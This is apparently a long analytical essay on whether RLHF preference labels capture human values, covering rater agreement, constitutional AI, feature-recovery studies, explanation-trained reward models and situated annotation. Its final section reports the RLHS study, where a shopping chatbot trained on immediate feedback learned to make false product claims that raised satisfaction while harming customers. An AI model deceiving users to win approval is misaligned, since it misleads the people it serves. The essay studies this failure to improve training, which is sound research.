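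Anthropic came closer to a descriptive design. Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but told them that lying isn't helpful. They collected two sets of labels. For one, workers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful answer. For the other, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. So even without detailed guidelines, the question workers were asked had a large effect on which value their labels reflected.

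*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) is about what authority a rater's choice has over the company. Raters may be stand-ins who extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may be witnesses, whose choices are evidence about a fact or about what the community thinks. Or they may be representatives, who have some right to decide how the system behaves because they are a fair sample of the public. If a rater and a designer disagree about the camera, the designer can overrule a stand-in, should take a witness's opinion into account, and has to partly give way to a group of representatives. Coyne classes InstructGPT's raters as stand-ins and Anthropic's as witnesses.

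The classification helps explain why a label can be good data and still poor evidence of human values. A rater who stands in for the designers has made a mistake if she disagrees with them, so it makes sense to check her work against theirs. The same check would ruin a survey of public opinion by removing the people whose views differ. Coyne also points out that raters told to make sure answers are helpful, truthful and harmless aren't told whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. Raters may then answer different questions, and nobody could tell from their labels.

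Prescriptive data rarely shows which rule led to each label, although it could. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) reports that annotators normally don't record the guideline they relied on, and identifies only one earlier method, for detecting antisemitism, that required them to.

### Who the raters were and how often they agreed

Nineteen of InstructGPT's roughly 40 raters answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Three quarters of the respondents were under 35. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Anthropic's Mechanical Turk workers lived in the United States, because spot checks of an international group had suggested lower quality. Partway through collection, Bai and colleagues found that about 20 workers had supplied roughly 80% of the data. The finished collection held about 160,000 comparisons. Anthropic's descriptive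 design invited workers' own opinions, but it drew them repeatedly from a small group.

Two other datasets provide a comparison for the agreement rates. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the summary-writing project whose method InstructGPT followed. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports a trial in which some crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately, while others gave a single overall preference. Guessing between two answers would produce 50% agreement.

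| Source of the labels | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Raters with one another | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, screened raters | Raters with one another | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, raters who took no screening test | Raters with one another | 77% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with workers | 63% |
| *Safe RLHF*, one overall preference | Raters with one another | 62% |
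| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness only | Raters with one another | 69% |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety only | Raters with one another | 67% |

These figures come from different tasks, so they are weak evidence about which project had better raters. Still, InstructGPT's unscreened raters agreed more often than its screened ones, so there is no sign that screening increased agreement, though it may have made the group more sensitive to harm.

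Low agreement can mean that people were careless, that the answers were about equally good, or that the raters care about different things. The summary project provides some evidence for the first two. Its researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons together. Discussion could apparently resolve much of their disagreement, although some researchers may simply have been persuaded by their colleagues. A majority of three raters matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time, up from 72% for single raters, as one would expect if some of the errors were random.

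The Safe RLHF figures suggest that raters also disagree because they weigh values differently. Agreement was five to seven points higher about which answer was more helpful, or safer, than about which was better overall. In the camera quarrel, two raters could agree that the refusal is more useful to the woman and that the trial plan is kinder to her children, and still choose differently. This fits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account, in which a person judges each option by several values before weighing them up, but the difference in agreement is too small to explain most of the disagreement.

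### Labels written by language models

By 2024 the basic arrangement had changed little. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, say that a small set of paid contractors makes the comparisons behind RLHF, instructed by an even smaller set of employees. Ryan Lowe knew the process first-hand because he had helped build InstructGPT. In 2026, Coyne still calls RLHF the dominant method, with DPO gaining ground, but identifies a major new trend of using language models to produce the preference labels. During their audit, Smart and colleagues also found so many papers using models in place of human raters that they added a question about whether the researchers had consulted any people. Both accounts rely on published research, which is a good guide to the direction of change but doesn't reliably show how many raters any company employs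 in 2026, or for what.

In the best-known version, constitutional AI, developers write a constitution, which is a list of principles for the model to follow. To label the camera quarrel, they would give a language model the woman's message, the two replies and a principle such as "choose the reply that better respects the user's right to decide about her own home". The model picks the refusal, and the rest of the training continues as before. According to Coyne, early studies found that such labels work about as well as human labels on standard tests, or better, and they cost much less.

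The record in the dataset looks the same as one from a rater, but no particular person has read the two replies and preferred one, so the label can't show what a rater values, even indirectly. Coyne argues that the principle extends the designers' judgment, while the model's understanding of "respects" comes from the vast amount of human writing it learned from. That writing may well reflect widely shared moral views.

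### What comparisons do well

One strength of human comparisons as a source of information about what people want is that raters react to an actual answer. In the plaza study, men who only imagined the screen objected to it far more often than men who had it in front of them. Similarly, someone asked in an interview whether a chatbot should help her refuse her children might object because she pictures something cold and rude, whereas a rater has read the friendly draft. The weakness is that raters judge what is visible. For example, Anthropic's workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

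Raters also don't need to be good at describing themselves. Being articulate helps a lot in an interview but hardly at all in choosing the better of two replies. Bai and colleagues expect human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". Most people can tell at once that a message to a worried son sounds curt, for example, but few could write a rule for avoiding that tone. Rafailov and colleagues add that comparing two answers is often easier than writing an expert one.

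Comparisons are also easy to control. Researchers can hide which model wrote which answer, swap the order, and show the same pair to 20 strangers who don't know one another's choices. An interviewer can repeat a script but is always part of the conversation, and a person who has just explained her objection to the camera can't answer the same question as if for the first time. Researchers could calculate the agreement rates above, including the low ones, because several raters judged the same pairs independently.

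Each comparison is cheap, particularly when one ranking yields up to 36 of them. Ouyang and colleagues say their data and training cost a fraction of what it cost to train GPT-3. Annotation can still be expensive in total, which Coyne cites as one reason representative datasets are rare.

Unscreened raters who had contributed nothing to InstructGPT's training preferred its answers to GPT-3's about as often as the training raters did. This rules out the possibility that the model had merely learned the habits of its 40 training raters. The unscreened raters came from the same two suppliers, though, so the result does not prove that people in general would agree.

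Perhaps the biggest practical advantage of a label is that it is ready to use. In the last phase of their project, Bai and colleagues collected choices, retrained their models and gave workers the new versions about once a week for five weeks. The plaza researchers needed six to eight months to write their coding manual. The label on the refusal goes into the loss function unchanged, but somebody would first have to decide whether the woman's remark about her new friend should become a rule, a sample answer or a question for the chatbot to ask.

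## Reasons: what a preference label leaves out and an explanation adds

The woman's remark about her new friend at least includes her reason for objecting, while a label leaves out the rater's reason for choosing. Information theory gives a rough measure of this loss. A label comparing two replies carries at most one bit of information, which is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. It carries less if the choice was predictable. If 70% of raters pick the refusal, each new label carries 0.88 bits on average.

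Suppose the two replies differ in accuracy, length, warmth, caution and formality, and that a rater may count each difference for the refusal, against it or not at all. That makes 3⁵, or 243, patterns, and identifying one of them takes almost eight bits. Even if every difference that counts has the same weight, 96 of the patterns lead the rater to choose the refusal. Raters can also make the same choice for opposite reasons. One may choose the refusal because its friendly wording will spare the children's feelings, and another because that rater thinks the children should be told no.

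A ranking gives less information than the same number of independent comparisons. A rater who ranks nine answers produces 36 pairwise labels but at most about 18 bits of information, because many of the comparisons follow from the others.

### Three raters and two new pairs

Three raters might all pick the refusal over the camera trial for different reasons. Asha might pick it because she thinks the woman should decide what happens in her own home, Ben because the other reply felt like a lecture, and Carla because the refusal was short and ready to send.

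The woman writes again because her son has offered to take over her bank account. One new pair of replies contains a long draft that turns him down and a one-line message that accepts, and neither includes a lecture. In another pair, the refusal is short but includes a lecture on gratitude, and the acceptance is long but has no lecture.

| Rater | Reason for picking the refusal in the camera quarrel | Long refusal or one-line acceptance | Short refusal with a lecture or long acceptance without one |
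|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | The woman should decide | Refusal | Refusal |
| Ben | No lecture | No preference | Acceptance |
| Carla | Short and ready to send | Acceptance | Refusal |

The three raters gave the camera quarrel the same label, so in the dataset they appear to agree perfectly. A reward model trained on those labels has no basis for predicting that the raters will disagree about the bank account. One honest sentence from each rater explaining their choice would have been enough to fill in the table.

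### Recovering reasons from many choices

Nobody trains a reward model on a single pair, though. With many varied comparisons, a developer can estimate how much each feature counts on average without asking anybody for a reason. The Bradley–Terry model makes this fairly simple. Treat the gap between two replies' scores as a sum of weights, one for each feature on which they differ, and suppose a large group of raters judges all three pairs:

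- In the camera quarrel, 70% pick the refusal, so independence + no lecture + brevity = 0.85.
- In the first bank pair, 57% pick the refusal, so independence − brevity = 0.28.
- In the second bank pair, 63% pick the refusal, so independence + brevity − no lecture = 0.53.

Solving these equations gives weights of about 0.49 for independence, 0.20 for brevity and 0.16 for the absence of a lecture. Real choices are noisier, and the effects of features may not add up, but the principle is sound and is the best defence of labels as evidence about values.

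The method cannot separate the effects of features that always occur together. If every refusal in the dataset were also the shorter reply, the developer could learn the sum of the weights for independence and brevity but not each weight. The method also cannot identify a reason that no pair tests. No number of labels on the camera pair, for example, could reveal that the woman would accept a device that hides who is visiting. Finally, a weight describes how a feature correlates with a rater's choices. The feature may not have caused those choices, and the rater may not offer it as a justification. Bold headings, for example, might sway people who would never cite them to defend a moral judgment.

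### Features in real preference data

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of recovery on seven real datasets. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems. For each remaining pair of answers, they turned both into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtracted one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then described the difference with 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair.

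A language model read five pairs of answers in which a feature was strong and described the feature in a few words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers kept the description only if a second model, using it, could tell better than chance which answer had more of the feature. Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from these few features, all of which people can name, scored 0.672 on average, while a reward model trained on the same choices scored 0.766. The predictions from the features therefore improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as the reward model did.

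The first steps don't use the labels, so they also show which preferences a dataset can measure. Raters for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction, to start conversations that touch on values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. The Community Alignment team told a single model to write four answers with diverse values, and these differ more in content. The way answers are generated therefore determines much of what raters can express.

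The datasets also conflict. On LMArena, a public website where visitors compare answers from different models, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. Developers often mix datasets, and a model trained on both would get contradictory signals about refusals. The conflict may reflect different instructions rather than opposite values, because Anthropic had asked its workers to look for harm in one of its two sets of labels.

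Movva and colleagues then found LMArena pairs in which one answer refused and the other was typically unsafe, and reversed the label on up to 1,000 of them so that the refusal became the preferred answer. A reward model trained on the original labels picked the right answer on 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test on which guessing gives 25%. A model trained on the changed labels was right on 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other subjects.

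So a feature recovered from labels can be specific enough to act on. But the researchers overruled the choices of LMArena's visitors because they judged those choices to be wrong, not because they discovered that the visitors secretly valued safety. Coyne's account allows this when raters stand in for the designers, but the researchers could not have learned from the labels that they should do it.

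Another result shows that a preference weight can easily be mistaken for a value. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically central or left-leaning. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. A written reason such as "I wanted a cheap hotel" would have made this clear. Without it, a reward model may learn to penalise environmental advice even where it is relevant.

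Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not cause people's choices, and add that a model can learn a feature either way. Changing one thing at a time helps to find a cause. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instructs a language model to suggest reasons for a reward model's preference, limited to features that a small edit could add or remove. If deleting the lecture from the trial plan hardly changed the plan's score, the lecture did not cause the low score. Testing a person this way is harder, because people remember the first version.

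### An audit by category

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) derived seven categories of values from papers in philosophy, ethics and related journals instead of letting the data suggest features. Five researchers sorted 6,501 items from Anthropic's dataset into these categories, after a trial on 200 items in which their agreement was high (an alpha of 0.85). The team trained a classifier on the results, and it gave the correct category in 84% of the 500 cases that people checked. They ran it on three complete datasets: Anthropic's, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, and Alpaca GPT-4, a set of instructions with answers written by GPT-4. The table gives the two most common categories overall and the rarest.

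| Category | Anthropic, chosen answers | Anthropic, rejected answers | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that these datasets lean heavily towards useful information and contain little about justice or well-being. This is a convincing description of what the conversations are about, and it matters because a model can't learn much about rights from data that rarely mention them. But it reveals almost nothing about what raters preferred. Where the team compared chosen and rejected answers, the profiles were nearly identical, and they did not make this comparison for the other two datasets.

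One would expect this result from the method. The category depends mostly on the user's request, so a question about where to get a flu vaccination counts as information seeking whatever the answer. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words. Each chosen conversation is the same as its rejected partner until the last reply, so in longer conversations the classifier probably never reached the difference. The refusal and the trial plan in the camera quarrel would most likely receive the same category.

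### Whether an ordering can hold a justification

Better datasets could solve some of these problems, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a model that has only people's preferences is unlikely to predict what someone would endorse when the options are new. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) extend the argument in *Full-Stack Alignment*, pointing out that an ordering doesn't record a "because" or an "in order to". A person may value honesty because it makes trust possible, or look after their health in order to be there for their children. Someone who puts career before relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure, and the ordering is the same in both cases. Tan Zhi-Xuan helped lead both papers, so they aren't independent support for each other.

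Edelman and colleagues think leaving out reasons does the most harm when groups disagree. Suppose one group defends free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another wants limits because some speech damages people's dignity. They can question each other's reasons and perhaps find a position both accept. But if the data records only their opposite rankings, the disagreement looks like a difference in taste.

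Edelman and colleagues qualify this claim by writing that orderings cannot encode justifications "without impractically large state spaces", meaning without describing the options in enormous detail. Suppose the woman could compare any two situations, described in full. She might accept a device that shows only that somebody is with her and reject one that shows who it is, but accept the second device if all her visitors were plumbers. We could infer from these choices that she objects to her family learning about a certain kind of relationship. A rich enough ordering can therefore reveal what a preference depends on, which is a large part of what we mean by a reason.

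The problem is how many comparisons raters might have to make. If twenty yes-or-no circumstances might matter, there are about a million possible situations and 550 billion pairs of them. The older person in Friedman and colleagues' invented interview explained their reasons in two sentences.

A developer could avoid most of those comparisons by estimating one weight for each circumstance, as in the bank example. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this approach but don't think it is enough. It assumes that people can always trade one value against another. It also treats a concept such as helpfulness as a feature of the text, when judging whether a reply is helpful requires working out what the person was trying to do. Finally, it records trade-offs without justifying them.

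Edelman and colleagues add that somebody has to choose which comparisons to make. To find out whether people have integrity, you might ask whether they tell the truth when it is unkind or keep promises under pressure, but you would only think of those questions if you already understood integrity. Similarly, nobody would write a pair of replies about hiding a visitor's identity without suspecting that it might matter.

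The critics are right about existing preference datasets, which contain a tiny and unsystematic selection of comparisons. In principle, though, they should claim only that even a complete ordering would omit whether people endorse the things their choices depend on. Carla might pick the shorter message every time and still agree that brevity is a poor reason for taking the mother's side.

Replacing labels with sentences doesn't solve everything, and Edelman and colleagues are almost as critical of values written as plain text as they are of preference labels. An instruction to be helpful does not settle whether a chatbot should give a student the answers to a take-home exam, and people asked for their values often reply with political slogans. Two raters who both write that an answer is "truthful" may mean different things. Edelman and colleagues want structured descriptions of values that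 include their justifications, but concede that such descriptions are still mostly theoretical.

### Training on explanations

If explanations contain information that labels lack, adding them to the training data should produce better reward models. The first good test of this idea had disappointing results. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people judge most pairs of answers. These raters scored each answer on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness, then said which answer was better and by how much, and explained why in writing. The researchers trained one model to write an explanation before giving its verdict and another to give only the verdict, then tested both on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons in which the better answer is known.

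*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result, using a different method and different tests. The table compares the two results and includes the other kinds of detail that the 2024 study tried.

| Study | Extra information | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Bukharin and colleagues | How strongly raters preferred their choice | 91.5% | 92.7% |
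| Wang, Bukharin and colleagues | Four more qualities besides helpfulness | 93.0% | 92.4% |
| Wang, Bukharin and colleagues | Written explanations | 90.0% | 88.1% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, smaller model | Written explanations | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, larger model | Written explanations | 80.3% | 84.6% |

In the 2024 study, data on preference strength helped only when the researchers gave strong preferences more weight in training. Requiring a wider score gap for stronger preferences brought no overall gain. Explanations raised the score on difficult chat questions from 80.0% to 82.2% but lowered scores on everything else, especially maths and code.

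The two teams used explanations differently. The 2024 team trained its model to reproduce the raters' wording. The 2026 team used GPT-5 to break each human explanation into separate points, such as "exceeds the 100-character limit". Its model listed reasons and then gave a verdict. The model earned a reward only if the verdict was right, and the reward was larger if the list matched more of the human points and placed them higher. Rewarding the reasons alone failed because the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

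The starting model may also matter. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes training a reward model to write critiques before scoring. This worked with a model already trained to reason before answering, but not with an ordinary chat model. The 2024 model was also an ordinary chat model, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the explanations alone.

Training on labels alone also changed the reasons models gave. Before training, the larger model in the 2026 study matched 25% of the points humans made. Label-only training reduced this to 21%, while training on explanations raised it to 37%. With labels alone, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Yet the label-trained and explanation-trained versions predicted the human choices they trained on about equally well. *R-Align* (2026) describes the same weakness in reward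 models, which can come to rely on length or formatting because labels supervise only the final decision.

The 2026 study includes an example like that of Asha and Carla, but with models instead of people. A user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, picked the same answer as the human expert. The expert gave four reasons, including that the other answer broke the limit and left out the product's name. o3 gave three of these reasons, while o3-mini gave none and instead praised the winner's emojis and its heading, which labelled the advertisements as under 100 characters. Someone who looked only at the choices would rate the two models equally.

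These results favour explanations, but most of the gain concerns faults that anyone can check. When breaking up the explanations, the researchers kept concrete points about the answers and filtered out general subjective statements, so they might have discarded "It's her home". The tests lean towards maths, code and knowledge. On the safety questions, which are closest to moral judgments, the larger model scored 93.6% with or without explanations. No test of this kind has yet shown that reasons like Asha's make a reward model better at judging family quarrels.

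### Explanations made up afterwards

All of this assumes that people know why they chose. Movva and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people often don't. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. They based their explanations on ideas about what makes stockings good.

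Raters may also give reasons that didn't drive their choices. In the 2024 data, they preferred the second answer in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%. The second answers may have been slightly better, but Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also suggest that people favour what they read last. A rater who picked a refusal because it came second would probably explain her choice by citing something about the refusal itself.

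Some developers now train models to write reasons for preference labels that came without any. *GRAM-R²* (2025) does this by training a model on about 40,500 examples that include reasons. The generated reasons may be sensible arguments for the rater's choice and useful for training, but they are not evidence of what the rater was thinking.

Some evidence suggests that raters' explanations are not arbitrary. Movva and colleagues took 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment for which raters had explained their choices, and had a language model compare each explanation with the features their method had found in the pair. The explanation matched at least one feature in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random from those not active in the pair. This shows that people usually mention real differences between the answers. It doesn't show that those differences determined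 their choices, since someone who invents a reason afterwards will also look for a real difference to cite. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers couldn't do so because the items they compared were identical.

An explanation can be useful even if it didn't cause the choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that on some psychological theories, reasons rarely motivate people's actions, but people still use them to justify what they do. If the aim is a chatbot that behaves in ways people can defend, a justification may be a better guide than the actual cause of a choice. The woman may have disliked the camera at first sight and thought of her friend's privacy only when someone asked. Her explanation is still useful if it correctly predicts that she will accept a device that hides who is visiting.

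Researchers can also use a person's explanation to predict their other choices. Asha says she picked the refusal because the woman should decide, so she should prefer the long refusal in the first bank pair. If she picks the one-line acceptance instead, her explanation was incomplete. Researchers who collect both choices and reasons can use the reasons to decide which pairs to write next, then use the new choices to check the reasons.

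## Context: conditional wishes, situations and people who are not users

Asha picked the refusal because she thinks the woman should decide what happens in her own home. She might have picked the camera trial if she had known that the woman fell last month and lay on the floor all night. She would be sincere either way, but her reason depends on a condition she didn't mention. If she assumed, without noticing, that the woman was in good health, that assumption is hidden context. The term covers anything that affects a rater's judgment but is absent from the data, including who the rater is and what they were trying to do.

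### What people ask for in forty words

People do state conditions when they have room to write. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 instructions to an imaginary AI. The instructions come from a survey of people in 75 countries, part of the PRISM dataset that Movva and colleagues also studied. The survey asked people to describe, in two to five sentences, how the AI should always behave and what it should avoid, and invited them to say how its behaviour should differ between settings such as professional help and storytelling.

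One researcher sorted the answers into categories from an existing list of values, with a few changes. She noted whether each person wanted a value, opposed it or was unclear about it. A second coder, who independently sorted a tenth of the answers, agreed with her only moderately, so small differences between categories mean little. The table gives the number of people in each group for the five most popular values and for three that many people opposed.

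| Subject of the instruction | Wanted it | Mixed or unclear | Opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Warmth and support | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Usefulness | 334 | 0 | 0 |
| Politeness | 331 | 4 | 4 |
| Keeping people safe | 319 | 10 | 0 |
| Sounding or acting human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails, meaning limits on what the AI will say | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users, including through bias | 12 | 5 | 265 |

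Truthfulness, which 49% of people requested, was the only value that more than a quarter asked for. Most of them just used words such as "factual" or "accurate", and those who explained further meant different things. Some wanted the facts from all sides so they could make up their own minds. Others wanted the consensus of experts, or cited sources, and a smaller group mentioned science or processes such as peer review. Still others wanted the truth even when it is unpopular, and objected to "political correctness". On a question where most experts agree but much of the public doesn't, an answer that gives only the expert view would satisfy some of these people and annoy others. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale think a single reward model is unlikely to capture all these differences.

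They are probably right about contested questions, though the meanings of truth would rarely conflict over a fact like the date of a battle. They don't count how many people held each view. One common request, that the AI admit when it is unsure, seems compatible with all of these views.

Many of the wishes were conditional. One person wanted no abusive language "unless expressly requested", and another wanted an AI that never sounds human unless someone asks it to. Others wanted answers to suit the user's age. People also described cases where a general rule had failed them. One was frustrated when a chatbot refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. But some people wanted rules without exceptions, such as that the AI should never refuse to discuss a topic.

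Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale report that people often made such distinctions but don't say how often. The nearest figure is the 12% who asked for customisation, but that category combines adapting to circumstances with adapting to a particular user. The survey had also asked about different settings, so some people may have mentioned conditions only because of the question.

The two researchers also argue that binary comparisons can't capture conditions of this kind. This is too strong for conditions that appear in the user's message, because a reward model takes the request as input along with the answer. If raters reject abuse in reply to an ordinary question but choose it when a novelist asks for a foul-mouthed villain, the model can learn the exception, provided the dataset contains enough requests of both kinds. It can't learn a condition that the message doesn't reveal, such as that the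 user is eleven years old or that the retired woman has been falling.

The answers average 40 words, and the median person spent 13 minutes on the whole survey of about 20 questions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale therefore treat the answers as what was uppermost in people's minds. People may leave out things they want but take for granted, and someone who asks for facts isn't necessarily rejecting interpretation. Only 41 of the 1,500 mentioned privacy, for example, but the others may still care who reads their conversations. People with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness, and men were about 12 points less likely to ask for warmth. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale present these differences only as hypotheses for later studies.

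A written instruction of this kind is more informative than a label because it states a value and sometimes a condition. But nobody could ask the writers, as an interviewer would, what they meant by "accurate" or which experts they trust.

What people know also affects how they apply their values. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations from PRISM and found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of those responses contained at least one error, and in two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. An expert on Italian comics, by contrast, tested the model until it made something up. Two cases are only anecdotal evidence, and those users may not have been among the people who asked for truthfulness, but they show how someone could value accuracy and still reward errors because they can't recognise them.

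### Situated values

Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues argue in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (2024) that values are situated, meaning that what a value requires depends on the user, the AI system and their circumstances at a particular time. This is a more ambitious claim than those discussed so far, in which context affects how people apply a value they already hold. The argument draws on feminist epistemology, which studies how gender and social position affect what people know.

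According to Arzberger and colleagues, people can differ about what a value means, what serves it and how important it is relative to other values. Fairness can mean doing as much as possible for the worst-off, or treating like cases alike. People who agree on the first meaning should still act differently in different settings. A lender who wants to protect the worst-off should be especially careful not to approve loans that push people into debt. A hospital with the same aim should worry more about missing a diagnosis, because an untreated illness is harder to put right.

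In the camera quarrel, independence could similarly mean that the woman lives without anyone watching, or that she stays in her own flat instead of moving to a care home. The camera threatens the first and might help preserve the second. After a bad fall, she might keep the same idea of independence but care more about safety.

Arzberger and colleagues illustrate the problem for preference labels with an invented rater who asks a chatbot how to deal with stress. One answer offers practical advice and the other sympathy. The rater is under acute stress at the time and picks sympathy. Training on this choice favors sympathy in general, so the model starts to offer it to people who need advice.

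One stressed rater would make little difference to a large dataset, because other raters would be in other moods. A situation that raters share and users don't is more serious, because hiring more raters doesn't average out its effect. People who judge answers for pay are at work, usually have no personal stake in the user's problem, and won't have to live with the result.

As a remedy, Arzberger and colleagues propose situated annotation, in which raters would record their situation and the values behind each judgment, along with the judgment itself. Users would do the same once the system is in use. The researchers admit that a situation involves an almost infinite number of factors, so someone has to choose which to record. They suggest starting from psychologists' classifications of situations. Their work is a perspective paper, and they didn't test whether any of this improves a model.

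Arzberger and colleagues also write that it may be impossible to fix a value's concrete meaning before a situation arises. If this were always true, interviews held in advance would be no better than labels, since a developer could use neither to decide what to do in later situations. But they accept that situations have a lot in common and that groups of people share values. Their more modest claim, that designers should find out which circumstances matter, is convincing and fits the plaza survey, where many people's answers depended on where the screen was.

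### The same answers as text and as speech

Researchers can test the effect of a circumstance by changing it while keeping the answers the same. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) compares text and speech in this way. The researchers took 100 exchanges from PRISM, each with two answers, and converted the answers to audio with a speech program. They randomly assigned people in the United States to read or listen to the answers. Both groups saw the earlier conversation as text. Participants scored both answers from 1 to 100, then chose a winner or declared a tie. After the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check, 94 participants remained, and each answer had eight to ten ratings in each format.

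Readers and listeners gave the same answer the higher average score in 53 of the 100 exchanges, which is not significantly different from chance. The two groups favoured different answers in 68% of the 40 exchanges where the request made sense only with the previous turn, and in 35% of the others. Longer answers scored higher in both formats, and the effect was about 40% larger for text.

The table shows average scores for the three exchanges with the largest disagreements.

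| Request | Answer | Readers | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interesting fact about fish | Three facts | 82.2 | 58.2 |
| An interesting fact about fish | One fact | 47.8 | 90.7 |
| A six-month wrestling storyline | Richer story that breaks off early | 44.9 | 90.1 |
| A six-month wrestling storyline | The other story | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Something lighter to watch | Suggestion followed by stray invented dialogue | 68.4 | 33.7 |
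| Something lighter to watch | Suggestion without it | 66.4 | 75.2 |

The comments help explain these results. A reader praised the three fish facts for doing what the user asked, while a listener complained that the user had wanted only one. Listeners also had to hear the stray dialogue, which readers could skip. Across the study, listeners used the words "user" and "help" more often in their explanations, while readers wrote more often about "detail". Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listeners think more about whether an answer serves the person, and readers more about its content.

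However, the 53% figure probably exaggerates the effect of format. In a follow-up using 30 of the exchanges, the researchers randomly split the raters for each format into two halves and compared them. The halves favoured the same answer only 54% of the time for text and 56% for speech. Each half had only four or five ratings per answer, so its averages were less reliable than a full group's, but many of the 47 changes must still be noise. A statistical model of the individual scores provides better evidence. It fitted the data significantly better when the researchers let the effect of speech differ between exchanges, though there was no overall shift in one direction. Format therefore seems to change how people judge some answers, but it is hard to say how many.

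The experiment covers only harmless topics, and the listeners heard text that was written for reading. It shows that people weigh thoroughness and brevity differently when they listen, but it doesn't show whether listening changes how much they care about an old woman's independence. Still, if she talks to her chatbot aloud, a developer shouldn't assume that readers' labels will predict which reply she would like.

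### What happens after the conversation

Both groups in that experiment judged an answer right after reading or hearing it, so neither could know what would happen if the user acted on it.

A value scenario, a short story VSD designers write about a technology in use, continues past that point. A design team might write one about the refusal, in which the woman sends it and her children drop the subject. Her daughter, who lives nearest, is still frightened and starts visiting every evening. The new friend doesn't want to meet the family and stops coming. A few years later, chatbots have written so many friendly refusals that children no longer take them seriously. A manufacturer starts selling a camera disguised as a smoke alarm, and some families install it without asking.

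The daughter and the friend are indirect stakeholders, and so are the parents in other families who end up with hidden cameras. The chatbot could improve its refusal by adding an offer, such as a phone call every morning, which might have reassured the daughter enough to keep her at home. The team could then show raters this third reply.

Raters give some thought to other people. InstructGPT's raters flagged harmful advice, and a thoughtful rater might well picture the frightened children. But she has to guess how they will react, and she has no reason to think about the effect of a million similar refusals. The design team is guessing too, so it would still have to ask real daughters and friends.

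Some evidence suggests that leaving out later consequences harms training. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a chatbot that advises shoppers. In each simulated conversation, the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. A customer who bought something unsuitable got a utility of −1, and one who bought nothing got 0. For a suitable purchase, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid £500 when a £400 product was also suitable got 0.8.

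The researchers trained the chatbot on feedback from a larger language model, which played the customer and gave its feedback at the end of each conversation. Satisfaction rose steadily during training while utility fell, eventually below zero. In one example, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three televisions had it, but the chatbot claimed that two did.

Liang and colleagues explain this by noting that a rater who judges advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the prediction. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by making the customer too optimistic. In their alternative, a language model first simulates what the customer buys and whether it meets their needs, and the rater sees this before giving feedback. Training on these later ratings raised both satisfaction and utility. The simulation can be wrong,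 but it doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims about the products, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. Human participants in an online study also made better choices with the chatbot trained this way and were more satisfied with it.

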